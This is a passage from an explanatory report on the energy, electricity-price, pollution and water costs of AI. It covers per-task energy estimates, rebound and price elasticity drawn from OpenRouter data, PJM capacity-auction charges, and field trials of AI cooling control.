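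*Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) tested simple and complex AI agents on software tasks. The more complex agents generally used more energy but rarely performed better overall.

The IEA makes the strongest case that ordinary use of AI takes little electricity. If people replaced every conventional web search with a simple AI text query, those queries would use less than 4 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, under 1% of what data centres use today. At 0.24 Wh each, 4 TWh a year would power about 46 billion queries a day.

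The IEA adds that video, reasoning and agent tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple query. If 1% of these queries took a thousand times as much, the total would be about 11 times as high, or up to 44 TWh. A person who occasionally asks a chatbot for a recipe therefore has little reason to worry about the electricity, but we can't conclude the same about a company that runs agents all day.

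### The footprint of one long agent task

*Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze et al., 2026) analysed ten weeks of logs from an engineer who used the coding agent Claude Code. On each call, the model uses the conversation so far, including any code and test results. The provider caches earlier text so the model doesn't have to process it from scratch, but the model still has to read from the cache for every token it writes. In these logs, cached text made up 95% of all tokens, and the model read about 260 cached tokens for each token it wrote.

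The researchers compared two ways of estimating energy use. EcoLogits, an existing tool, bases its estimate for the AI chips on the tokens a model writes and gives 0.71 Wh for a typical call. Their own method also counts the cached text and gives 11.5 Wh. Over the ten weeks, the two estimates total about 10 and 250 kWh. Nobody has checked either method against a meter for conversations this long, so the true figure is uncertain by a factor of at least 25.

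Suppose an agent makes 300 calls to complete one large task. This would be a long task for the engineer in the study, whose requests took about five calls each and whose sessions averaged 89 calls. The table uses Google's 2024 emissions per kWh, which were 345 grams for the local grid and 94 grams after accounting for clean-power contracts.

| Assumed energy per call | Wh per call | kWh for 300 calls | CO2e, local grid | CO2e, after contracts |
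|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's median prompt | 0.24 | 0.07 | 25 g | 7 g |
| Typical coding call, EcoLogits | 0.71 | 0.21 | 73 g | 20 g |
| Typical coding call, with cached text | 11.5 | 3.5 | 1,190 g | 320 g |
| Average coding call, with cached text | 65 | 19.5 | 6,700 g | 1,800 g |

The lowest estimate is enough energy to run a 100-watt television for about 43 minutes, and the highest is enough for about eight days. The mean call uses almost six times as much energy as the median call, so the problem with medians applies here too. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that the engineer would have used about 60% less energy by starting each task in a new conversation.

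An engineer who did the same work in two days on a 50-watt laptop would use 0.8 kWh. The agent uses less electricity than the laptop on the first two estimates and more on the last two. But the agent saves the laptop's electricity only if the engineer switches the laptop off, and an engineer with two free days will probably start on other work.

### Attributional and consequential assessments

An *attributional* assessment estimates the share of existing impacts that belongs to a product, while a *consequential* assessment estimates what changes because the product exists. The assessments described above are attributional in practice, and Falk et al. and Morand et al. say so explicitly.

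Attributional and consequential assessments treat users' phones differently. An attributional assessment of an image generator assigns it part of the emissions from making the phones, in proportion to use. A consequential assessment leaves out phones that their owners would have bought anyway, but counts the full impact of any phone bought because of the image generator.

Only a consequential assessment can include rebound. Suppose a provider halves the energy per prompt from 0.24 to 0.12 Wh, and the resulting price cut raises use from 1 billion to 3 billion prompts. An attributional assessment per prompt would show a 50% improvement, even though total electricity use rises from 240 to 360 MWh. A consequential assessment would count that increase and deduct any energy that the extra prompts save elsewhere, for instance by replacing web searches.

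Falk and colleagues chose the attributional method because they wanted to describe the current impacts of training, and because non-specialists find it easier to understand. These are good reasons. A consequential assessment needs a baseline and an estimate of how demand responds to price, so it is subject to all the uncertainty in research on rebound effects.

The distinction between attributional and consequential figures also affects calculations of net benefit. The energy an AI controller saves in a building is a consequential figure, because it measures a change from a baseline. The usual figure for the controller's own footprint is attributional. Subtracting the footprint from the saving can therefore understate or overstate the net benefit. If the controller runs on a server with spare capacity, it adds less to total emissions than its assigned share. If its electricity comes from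 a gas plant that would otherwise have stood idle, it may add more than an estimate based on the grid average.

*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) predicts a large rebound for reasoning models. Demand for earlier digital services eventually levelled off, but a reasoning model can give better answers the more it computes, so providers may use any efficiency gain for more computation. This argument is plausible and consistent with the rapid construction of data centres, but the paper doesn't measure how demand responds to efficiency.

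Google's figures don't show whether total electricity use for Gemini prompts rose. If the average energy per prompt fell 33-fold, as the median did, the total rose only if the number of prompts grew more than 33-fold, and Google didn't publish prompt counts with its assessment.

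## Records of AI prices, use and electricity

Google's figures aren't enough to determine whether its efficiency gains lowered its total electricity use, but more data is available for the industry as a whole. The IEA estimates how much electricity data centres use, and researchers have collected prices and token counts from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of AI models. These records show that AI became much cheaper per task while total use rose. They don't directly show how much of the growth is rebound, because AI models also became more capable and reached more people over the same years.

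### Energy per task and total electricity use

The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centres worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. Use in AI-focused data centres rose by 50%, while world electricity demand grew by only 3%.

Over the same period, the energy used per AI task fell at least tenfold a year. If we assume for simplicity that AI data centres only answer requests, a tenfold fall in energy per task and a 50% rise in electricity use mean that the number of tasks grew 15-fold. Tenfold growth would have used up the whole saving. If efficiency caused all of the growth, rebound was 156%, which counts as backfire.

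But the major providers also reported three times as many active users as a year earlier. If the new users would have joined without the efficiency gains, those gains explain at most a fivefold increase in tasks per user, and rebound was at most 44%.

The same arithmetic gives a test for backfire. Since electricity use rose by 50%, efficiency gains can have raised it only if the number of tasks would have grown by less than 50% without them, however fast the energy per task fell. With three times as many users, backfire looks unlikely on this test. But efficiency gains probably brought in some of those users, because cheaper answers meant companies could afford to offer chatbots free. Brookes's argument about whole economies applies here too, since today's level of use may never have been possible with yesterday's efficiency.

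Investment also raises electricity use. Five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the IEA expects that spending to rise by 75% in 2026. The companies are building partly to meet expected demand, and some of the new capacity trains models instead of answering requests. The IEA warns that growth will depend on how investors feel about the returns, which has little to do with the energy used per task.

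The IEA projects that data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity, and that use at AI-focused centres will triple. This implies average growth of 14% a year for all data centres and 25% for AI-focused ones, well below the rates of 2025. The increase of 465 TWh is larger than the roughly 300 TWh that the agency thinks AI could save in buildings by 2035. However, data centres also do a lot of work unrelated to AI.

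### Which price has fallen

Buyers respond to prices, not to watt-hours, and estimates of how fast AI prices have fallen depend heavily on what researchers hold constant.

In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) reports a 600-fold fall in list prices per million input tokens, from the $60 OpenAI charged for GPT-3 in June 2020 to the $0.10 Google charged for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a far better model, in February 2025. Prices halved about every 1.1 years among cheap models and every 1.55 years among mid-range ones, but showed no steady trend among flagship models, the most expensive group. The halving times are rough, because time explains only 19% of the price variation among cheap models and 31% among mid-range ones, compared with 3% among flagships. Du also sorts models into groups partly by price, so a flagship model that drops below $5 per million tokens leaves the flagship group, which makes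 a falling trend among flagships hard to find.

Price per token is an incomplete measure because newer models often write many more tokens to answer the same question. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, therefore multiplies the price by the number of tokens a model needs to complete a standard test. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell about 5-fold a year on graduate-level science questions and 12-fold on competition mathematics. The estimate for software problems is also about 5-fold, but it is based on only 13 data points, and its margin of error includes the possibility of no fall.

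These rates are lower than most of the range from the research group Epoch AI, which Gundlach and colleagues give as 10- to 1,000-fold a year. They attribute the gap mainly to the fact that Epoch used only token prices, included the very fast early declines of 2023, and sampled fewer models.

The cost of using the best available model has risen. Gundlach and colleagues find that running the record-holding model on these tests became 3 to 18 times as expensive each year, although their data contain only five to seven record-holders per test. This can happen even while token prices fall. If tokens become ten times cheaper but the next improvement takes a hundred times as much computation, the best available answer costs ten times as much as before.

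A company that keeps using the same model for the same tasks pays less as the model's price falls, but a company that always upgrades to the best model may pay more for every task. Estimates that multiply a saving per task by the number of tasks usually assume the first case.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked weekly prices and use on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. The price of a model with given ability, speed and other features fell by 71% a year, but the average price buyers paid per token fell by only 17% a year, because they kept moving to more capable models. The posted prices of models already on sale barely changed. Weighted by use, they rose by about 11% a year, because two popular models ended their introductory discounts.

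| What researchers hold constant | Change per year | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a test | Cost falls 5- to 12-fold | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Ability, speed and other features | Price per token falls 71% (3.4-fold) | Zhang and colleagues |
| Nothing (average price paid) | Price per token falls 17% | Zhang and colleagues |
| The individual model, weighted by use | Price per token rises 11% | Zhang and colleagues |
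| Being the best model available | Cost of a test rises 3- to 18-fold | Gundlach and colleagues |

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the price of GPT-4-level ability fell about 1,000-fold in two years. Yet throughout 2025, buyers paid on average about $1 per million input tokens and $2–4 per million output tokens.

So buyers have spent much of the saving on higher quality, just as some drivers respond to better engines by buying heavier cars. This form of rebound would not show up in a count of prompts or tokens.

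AI prices can also fall without any drop in the electricity used per token. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms made AI about three times cheaper each year, and they attribute the rest of the price decline to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. When competition forces a provider to cut its price and accept a smaller profit margin, each token takes as much electricity as before. Customers use more AI at the lower price, and all of that extra use adds to electricity demand.

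### Why growth divided by price change is not an elasticity

Weekly use of OpenRouter grew nearly 14,000-fold, from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, according to Zhang and colleagues. Over those 32 months, the average price paid per token fell by about 39%. Dividing the growth in use by the fall in price, both measured in logarithms because the changes are so large, gives an "elasticity" of 19, at which a 10% price cut would multiply use by seven. The same calculation gives 2.9 when it uses the price of a fixed level of ability, which fell about 27-fold.

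Neither figure measures how buyers respond to price. An elasticity compares how much people buy at two prices when nothing else differs, but here much else changed. OpenRouter was a young company that gained customers, those customers built new products, and the models on sale in 2026 could do things that no model could do in 2024 at any price. Economists call such changes a shift in demand, as opposed to a movement along an unchanged demand curve.

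Token counts show the effect of new abilities. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) separately counts OpenRouter's agentic tokens, those in responses that end with the model calling an outside tool, for example to run code or open a file.

| Month | All tokens, trillions | Agentic tokens, trillions | Agentic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2.2 | 0.01 | 0.3% |
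| September 2025 | 21.4 | 1.8 | 8.5% |
| December 2025 | 26.0 | 5.6 | 21.5% |
| April 2026 | 91.2 | 49.2 | 53.9% |
| September 2026 (27 days) | 483.3 | 371.1 | 76.8% |

From June to September 2025, agentic use accounted for between 8.2% and 8.7% of the tokens OpenRouter handled each month. On 29 September Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, which greatly extended what AI agents could do, and the agentic share then rose every month. Over the following year agentic tokens grew about 200-fold, while all other tokens grew less than 6-fold. If agentic use had grown only as fast as other use, OpenRouter would have handled about 123 trillion tokens in September 2026 instead of 483 trillion.

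Falling prices still contributed to the growth. Agent tasks averaged 48,000 tokens per request and coding tasks 61,000, compared with 9,500 for other tasks. A 48,000-token request costs about 5 cents at $1 per million tokens, and would have cost $2.90 at GPT-3's launch price. An agent that makes hundreds of such requests needs both a capable model and a low price, so there is no correct way to divide the growth between ability and price.

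Token counts also overstate the growth in computing, because agents reread a lot of cached text, which takes less computation than new text. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) reports that cached text made up very roughly half of the tokens on OpenRouter by spring 2026. A 200-fold increase in tokens therefore doesn't imply a 200-fold increase in electricity use.

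OpenRouter is also a small part of the market. Google announced at its 2026 developer conference that it was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski used this figure to estimate a world total of roughly 5 to 7 quadrillion, of which OpenRouter handles about 2%. According to Zhang and colleagues, OpenRouter's token volume grew no faster than Google's, so its growth is not unusual. Its customers are less typical, because they are mainly app developers who can switch models by changing one line of text. They probably react more strongly to prices than large companies with negotiated contracts do.

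### Comparing providers of the same model

To measure the response to price alone, researchers need the same product sold at different prices. Demirer and colleagues found such cases among open-source models, which any company with enough chips can download and run. By late 2025, 14 of these models were each available from ten or more providers on OpenRouter. Providers often charged widely different prices for the same model, and those prices changed fairly frequently.

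The researchers collected each provider's daily token count, price, speed and other features, mostly by copying them from OpenRouter's website. Their regressions use 32,539 observations, each covering one model at one provider on one day, and make three comparisons:

1. Across all the open-source models on the same day, the price elasticity is 0.55. This is probably too low, because better models cost more and attract more users.
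2. Between providers of the same model, it is 1.08.
3. The strictest comparison also removes each provider's usual popularity and any change in the model's overall popularity that day. It relies on providers changing their prices relative to one another, and gives 1.11.

The last two estimates have standard errors of about 0.2. The third therefore has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.5, so even this estimate can't show whether the elasticity is above or below 1.

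Part of the measured response may come from OpenRouter's software rather than from customers. Developers can let the software choose a provider, partly based on price, so when a provider cuts its price, the software may send it more traffic without any customer making a decision. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge this. Their estimate also leaves out closed models such as Claude and Gemini, which accounted for more than half of the tokens. The owners of these models rarely change prices, and different providers charge nearly the same for them.

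#### Why the figure for the whole market should be lower

A customer who switches to a cheaper provider adds to that provider's sales without using any more AI. Suppose two providers each sell 100 million tokens a day. One cuts its price by 10% and its sales rise to 111 million, an elasticity of about 1.1. If 8 million of the extra 11 million tokens come from the other provider's customers, only 3 million are new use. If both providers cut their prices by 10%, the switching cancels out, each sells 103 million tokens, and the elasticity for the market is about 0.3.

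The 8 million figure is invented, and nobody has measured the real proportion. But since the models are identical, most of the response could easily be switching. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the elasticity for the whole market is substantially smaller than their estimate, and that backfire is unlikely in the short run.

#### Why the long-run figure may be higher

The estimates come from price changes over days, which is too short for a company to redesign a product or decide to use AI in a new department. Demirer and colleagues say long-run backfire therefore remains possible. Even switching to a better or cheaper model takes time. Zhang and colleagues estimate that buyers need about five and a half weeks to complete half of their adjustment, since they have to test the model on their own work first.

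Two model launches in February 2025 offer a hint that low prices create new use. Traffic to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model well short of the best, added to that of existing models. Almost all the traffic to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model, came from its predecessor. Demirer and colleagues compared the 20 days before and after each launch without a control group, so a large new customer arriving in those weeks could also explain the difference.

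### Other estimates

Other researchers have used the same marketplace with different methods and found lower elasticities.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, compares models with one another and finds that a 10% lower price is associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. This correlation has the same bias as the first comparison by Demirer and colleagues, because better models are often both more popular and more expensive. The study nevertheless reports some evidence of a Jevons paradox among cheap, fast models, whose total use rose sharply as developers built them into more products, but it doesn't estimate how much of that increase was due to price.

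Zhang and colleagues adjust for ability, speed and other features and get a price elasticity of about 0.7 for a typical model. They looked for price changes unrelated to a model's quality but found none they could rely on, and they warn that their figure is too low if expensive models have advantages that tests don't capture. Ability has a much larger effect in their data. Scoring one standard deviation higher on tests multiplies a model's share of use by about 15. By their estimates, the price would have to fall about 50-fold to have the same effect, though this figure is too high if the elasticity is too low.

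Lisk (2026), *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a student paper from New York University, shows how limited the data are. Changes in the prices of individual models over time make up 0.02% of the price variation in its 27 weeks of data. Lisk therefore groups models by company and class, so that a group's average price changes when its customers choose different models, and finds an elasticity of 0.78. Lisk also has to guess how much AI use happens outside the sample, and assumes it equals the use inside. If it is only half as large, the elasticity rises to 1.10.

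| Study | Price differences it uses | Elasticity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *State of AI* | Between models | 0.05–0.07 | Ignores differences in quality |
| Zhang and colleagues | Between models, adjusted for ability | 0.7 | Hidden advantages of expensive models |
| Zhang and colleagues | Changes in one model's price | 0.36 | Few price changes, large margin of error |
| Lisk | Changes in the average price of a group | 0.78 | Depends on the assumed market size |
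| Demirer and colleagues | Between providers of the same model | 1.08–1.11 | Counts switching between providers |

Every figure in the table describes demand for a particular product or group of products, so each includes some switching from other products. The most reasonable reading is that the short-run elasticity for AI as a whole is below 1, although hidden quality differences lower several of the estimates and no study has measured the market-wide figure directly.

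### What an elasticity near 1 means for electricity

Even without backfire, almost none of the energy saving remains when elasticity is near 1. The table applies the rebound formula to a tenfold gain in efficiency, assuming that computing is the only cost of AI and that providers pass the full saving on to customers.

| Elasticity | AI use | Electricity use | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 times as much | −80% | 11% |
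| 0.7 | 5 times as much | −50% | 45% |
| 1.0 | 10 times as much | No change | 100% |
| 1.11 | 13 times as much | +29% | 132% |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | +216% | 340% |

Ignoring changes in use would lead to an expected 90% fall in electricity use in every row. Even at an elasticity of 0.7, use grows fivefold and the saving shrinks to 50%. Small errors in the elasticity also matter more than they do for cars or boilers, because AI's efficiency improves so quickly. If the confidence interval around the strictest estimate by Demirer and colleagues applied to the whole market, electricity use could do anything from halve to triple within that interval.

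These results assume that providers can add computing capacity as demand grows, but at present they often can't. The IEA reports a shortage of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need and expects it to last until at least the end of 2027. A provider that has already paid for its chips has good reason to keep them busy as long as customers pay more than the electricity costs. If new software halves the computing time per answer, the provider can use the freed computing time to serve customers who were waiting, or lower its prices until the chips are fully used again. The chips then draw about as much power as before, so rebound is close to 100% even if demand responds only weakly to price.

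Over several years, the number of chips that companies install matters more. If demand is inelastic, companies with more efficient software can meet it with fewer new data centres, and electricity use will be lower than it would have been without the efficiency gains, even if it keeps rising. The IEA's totals can't be used to measure this saving, because they don't include how many data centres companies would otherwise have built.

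## Costs paid by electricity customers and neighbours

Some of the burdens of data centres fall on people who may never use AI. Other electricity customers may pay more for power stations and lines, people downwind breathe the exhaust, and towns share their water. A forecast in terawatt-hours or tonnes of CO2 doesn't show these effects.

### How a capacity auction spreads the cost

PJM Interconnection runs the electricity grid for 67 million people in 13 eastern US states and Washington, DC. Customers there pay for electricity and for *capacity*, a promise by power stations to be available in a future year. PJM buys most of this capacity in auctions, where every successful power station gets the same price per megawatt (MW).

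Suppose power stations offer 100 MW at $50 per MW a day and another 10 MW at $300. Existing customers need 95 MW, so the price is $50 and they pay $4,750 a day. If a data centre then needs 10 MW, the price rises to $300. The data centre pays $3,000 a day, but existing customers now pay $28,500 for the same 95 MW. Nearly all the extra money goes to the owners of the cheaper power stations, whose costs haven't changed.

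PJM's capacity price was $28.92 per MW per day for the year from June 2024, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). It has been above $269 in every auction since. PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates how much lower capacity charges would have been without existing and forecast data centres.

| Year of delivery | Price per MW-day | Data-centre load in the forecast | Charges due to data centres | Share of all capacity charges |
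|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 7,927 MW | $9.3 billion | 63% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | 11,993 MW | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | 17,071 MW | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | 21,470 MW | $6.3 billion | 38% |

Data centres account for $29.4 billion, or 46%, of all capacity charges in the four auctions, according to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026). Their share fell even as their forecast load nearly tripled, probably because a price cap in the last three auctions stopped extra demand from raising the price further.

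Other customers don't pay all of the $6.3 billion, because data centres buy capacity too. If all the data-centre demand forecast for 2028/29 arrives and data centres pay the auction price for it, they will pay about $2.5 billion, leaving about $3.8 billion for everyone else. Even the $3.8 billion may be too high. According to Power Magazine, PJM cautions that auction totals overstate what customers pay, because some suppliers own power stations or have private contracts and aren't exposed to the auction price.

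In the first half of 2026, wholesale power in PJM cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour (MWh). Monitoring Analytics calculates that it would have cost $103.40 without the effect of data centres on capacity charges. A household that uses 10 MWh a year would pay about $110 more a year if its supplier passed on the whole difference. Utility Dive (2026) points out that Monitoring Analytics' estimate leaves out any effect of data centres on transmission charges or on the price of electricity itself.

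Bills have also risen for reasons other than data centres. The wholesale cost was 50% higher than a year earlier, and the price of electricity itself accounted for about 60% of that increase. Capacity would have become more expensive even without data centres. Subtracting their $6.3 billion from the cost of the latest auction leaves about $10 billion, which implies a price of roughly $200 per MW a day, about seven times the 2024/25 price.

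In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) put most of the blame on PJM. They rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and they estimate that errors in PJM's model cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their employer, SemiAnalysis, sells research on data centres and electricity. The IEA also mentions slow grid connections for new power stations and rule changes that reduced the capacity credited to some gas plants. These explanations are compatible with the monitor's, since extra demand costs more in a badly designed auction. For the same reason, the two cost estimates probably overlap and shouldn't be added together.

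### Paying for demand that may not arrive

PJM normally buys capacity about three years ahead, so its demand forecasts have to include data centres that nobody has built yet. The IEA warns that developers may apply for connections in several places for a single project. In January 2026, the market monitor estimated that forecasts of unbuilt data centres had raised capacity prices by 61%, and existing and committed ones by 4%, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026). Charles River Associates notes that PJM lowered its demand forecast for 2027/28 after holding the auction for that year.

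If only half of the data centres forecast for 2028/29 arrive, they will pay about $1.3 billion for capacity instead of $2.5 billion. Other customers will have to cover the difference unless PJM can resell the surplus.

Consumer advocates from Maryland and four other states have asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to postpone PJM's capacity auction, planned for 9 December 2026, and order a separate one for data centres. PJM replied that it routinely deals with uncertain forecasts and that a late postponement would disrupt the market, according to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026). PJM also warned that removing data centres from the auction could make the power supply less reliable.

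That concern is reasonable, because the last two auctions each fell more than 6,500 MW short of PJM's target. High prices have attracted little new supply so far, and the latest auction secured only 525 MW of new or upgraded capacity. According to New Jersey's investigation, investors are wary because they don't know how much data-centre demand will materialise or how PJM will change its rules.

PJM planned an additional purchase to fill the gap, but FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM delayed the purchase (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*). Maryland's consumer advocate had warned that the purchase could cost customers as much as $562 million over the long term (Azhar, 2026, *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power*).

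### When new demand lowers prices

New demand can also make electricity cheaper for everyone. The IEA estimates that building power stations and grids usually accounts for 40–60% of an electricity system's total costs. These costs hardly change with the amount of electricity people use, so additional customers can share them.

Suppose an electricity system has fixed costs of $600 million a year and supplies 10 million MWh a year, an average of $60 per MWh. Data centres then add 1 million MWh of annual demand. If existing power stations and lines can meet that demand, average fixed costs fall to about $55 per MWh. If the system needs new ones that cost $120 million a year, the average rises to about $65. It stays at $60 if the new ones cost $60 million a year, or $60 for each extra MWh.

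Growing electricity demand doesn't always raise prices. According to the IEA, US states where demand grew faster between 2019 and 2024 generally did not have larger price increases. The IEA says earlier research by Wiser and colleagues found the same. Its comparison doesn't adjust for fuel prices, taxes or regulation, and state averages can hide local increases. Companies may also choose states where power is cheap. The data end before PJM's high capacity prices took effect in June 2025, so they don't capture the effect of those prices on bills.

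Texas has many new data centres too, but in March 2026 traders were agreeing fairly flat prices for electricity delivered there through to 2030. Texas has no capacity market, and developers are quickly adding solar, wind and batteries. Traders may also doubt that all the announced data centres will open, so the flat prices don't prove that data centres have no effect.

Data centres can raise or lower other customers' bills, depending mainly on how much spare capacity the electricity system has and how fast it can add more. A data centre can open in one or two years, while large power stations and lines usually take much longer. Data centres use power steadily, with average demand at 75–90% of their own peak, which helps spread fixed costs. But they often reserve much larger grid connections than they use, especially in their first years, so utilities may build too much.

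Demand during the busiest hours matters most. The IEA calculates that existing electricity systems could accommodate all the data centres expected by 2035 if those centres cut their use of grid power for 0.1–1% of the year, or about 9 to 88 hours. Operators could do this by using batteries or postponing some computing, but leaving chips idle often costs them more than they save on power.

### Rules that charge the operator

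Regulators also decide who pays for new lines. Under a *shallow* connection charge, a data centre pays only for its own link to the grid, and other customers share the cost of strengthening the network behind it. A *deep* charge also covers the cost of that work. Consumer advocates quoted in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (Howland, 2026) said that FERC's 2026 order on large customers in PJM did not settle who pays for these upgrades.

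Data centres next to power stations can avoid some charges. If a 300 MW data centre uses the output of a 300 MW plant on the same site, its net demand on the grid is zero. Under PJM's old rules, it could therefore avoid transmission charges, even though it still depended on the grid when the plant broke down. In December 2025 FERC found that these rules shifted costs to other customers, as the law firm Willkie (2026) explains. FERC has since accepted a 50 MW threshold for limiting the practice.

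| Rule | Effect on operators | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia: new rate class from January 2027 for steady loads above 25 MW | Minimum charges, exit fees and long-term commitments | Doesn't remove data centres from PJM's capacity auction |
| Québec: proposed rate for data centres above 5 MW | About double what large customers pay now | Still a proposal when the IEA described it |
| PJM: 50 MW threshold | Large sites can no longer subtract unlimited on-site generation | Sites that take little grid service may still shift costs |
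| Ireland: connection policy of 2025 | Large new users increasingly have to provide generation | Gas plants on site can pollute the neighbourhood |
| US federal pledge of 2026 | Companies promise measures such as paying for grid upgrades or new capacity | Voluntary |

Minimum charges address the risk of oversized forecasts. With a hypothetical 80% minimum, a company that reserves 100 MW but uses only 40 MW would pay for 80 MW, leaving other customers to cover the cost of 20 MW instead of 60 MW. The market monitor has proposed a separate capacity auction for data centres, which would go further because data centres' demand would no longer set the price for everyone else.

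Where bills rise, not all of the increase is a loss to society. Much of PJM's extra capacity revenue is a transfer from customers to the owners of existing power stations. It counts as a cost to customers, but the owners' gain offsets it in an account of the whole economy.

### Health damage from power stations and turbines

Air pollution harms people without giving anyone an equal gain. Most air emissions associated with data centres come from the power stations that supply them, according to *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026). Researchers usually estimate the health damage in five steps:

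1. They estimate how much electricity the data centres use and which power stations generate it.
2. They calculate those stations' emissions of sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and fine particles (PM2.5, less than 2.5 micrometres across).
3. They model how the pollution spreads and how many people breathe it.
4. They estimate the additional deaths and illnesses from studies of people exposed to different levels of pollution.
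5. They put a dollar value on each death and illness.

For example, if 1 million MWh causes 1,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide, each tonne causes 0.005 deaths and each death counts as $12 million, the damage is $60 million, or $60 per MWh. (These numbers are invented too.)

In the best-known estimate, from *The Unpaid Toll* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024), pollution linked to US data centres could cause up to about 1,300 premature deaths a year by 2030, with total health costs of more than $20 billion a year at the upper end. If data centres used the 325–580 terawatt-hours projected for 2028, $20 billion would be roughly $35–60 per MWh. Charging operators that amount would add about 30–55% to PJM's recent wholesale price.

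The link between power-station pollution and deaths is well established. *Predicting Public Health Impacts of Electricity Usage* (2025) cites an estimate that fine particles from US coal plants caused about 460,000 excess deaths between 1999 and 2020. How much pollution data centres will cause is much less certain, because nobody knows how much electricity they will use in 2030, and the damage depends on whether coal, gas or solar plants meet the extra demand. Any estimate of the damage in dollars also depends heavily on the value placed on a life.

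The same method can also increase estimates of AI's benefits. If an AI controller reduces a building's electricity use, it avoids some of this pollution, and estimates based only on energy bills omit that benefit.

On-site generators emit less in total than the grid's power stations but are often closer to homes. Han and colleagues estimated that backup generators in northern Virginia could cause $220–300 million of health damage a year if they emitted 10% of what their permits allow. At 1%, the damage would be about a tenth as large, so the result depends on how often the generators run. They may run more in future because a September 2026 order, described in the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026), lets PJM call on backup generators as a last resort in an emergency.

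Some operators also use gas turbines as their main power supply to avoid waiting for a grid connection. The IEA expects 15–27 gigawatts of on-site gas power at data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. People nearby bear much of the pollution. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026) reports that turbines at one site created a pollution hotspot across state lines.

### Local water use

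Many data centres cool their equipment by evaporating water. A typical text prompt uses less than a millilitre, but thousands of servers in one town can use a large share of the town's water supply.

In The Dalles, Oregon, Google's data centres used about 355 million gallons (1.3 billion litres) of water in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's water use. The city released the figures after a legal dispute with *The Oregonian*. In West Des Moines, Iowa, Microsoft's data centres used about 11.5 million gallons in July 2022, or 6% of the water district's total, according to figures the utility gave the Associated Press. Both figures cover all computing at the sites, not only AI.

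A data centre can use a large share of a city's water without causing a shortage. A city with plenty of water can sell more and spread the cost of its pipes over more customers, just as an electricity system with spare capacity can. If the city needs new wells or treatment plants, residents pay part of the cost unless the data centre's operator covers it. In The Dalles, Google agreed to pay about $28.5 million for improvements to the water system.

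Annual totals of water use can also understate the strain on local supplies, because evaporative cooling needs the most water in hot weather, when residents and farmers use more too. Operators can protect the local supply by switching to cooling systems that evaporate little or no water, but these often use more electricity, and other customers on the grid may pay for the added demand.

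## Field trials of smart buildings, thermostats and driverless travel

Field trials test a promised saving by comparing outcomes with and without the new system. Software that controls cooling equipment has saved energy in such trials, though less than the best-known claim suggests. Results were worse where people could change their behaviour. A smart thermostat saved no energy on average, and households that tried out life with a driverless car travelled much further.

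### Cooling equipment

The best-known claim is the title of an announcement by Evans and Gao (2016), *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*. DeepMind is Google's AI research company, and its software used neural networks to recommend cooling settings. DataCenterNews Asia reported that Google tested the software in a working data centre and published a graph of one typical test day, with the recommendations switched on and then off. One day is weak evidence for a lasting saving, since weather and computing load also change over a day.

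The 40% also covers only cooling. In Google's figures for Gemini prompts, cooling and other overhead used about a twelfth of the electricity. Cutting a share of that size by 40% would save about 3% of the total.

Data Centre Magazine (2026) still repeats the 40% figure, along with a 15% improvement in power usage effectiveness, which is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. This ratio can't fall below 1 and is already close to 1.1 in efficient data centres, so the 15% must refer only to the part above 1.

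DeepMind later let its software control the cooling directly and reported average savings of around 30% after some months.

Luo, Mankowitz and colleagues made a stricter comparison in commercial buildings, testing a similar system on the chillers, pumps and cooling towers at two sites for three months each. One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The AI system and the usual rule-based controller ran on alternate days. The researchers discarded data from the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

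The AI system used 9% less energy than the old controller at one site and 13% less at the other, and kept to the comfort limits about as well. Part of the saving came from running the cooling towers harder to produce colder water, which cut the chillers' electricity use by more than it raised the towers'.

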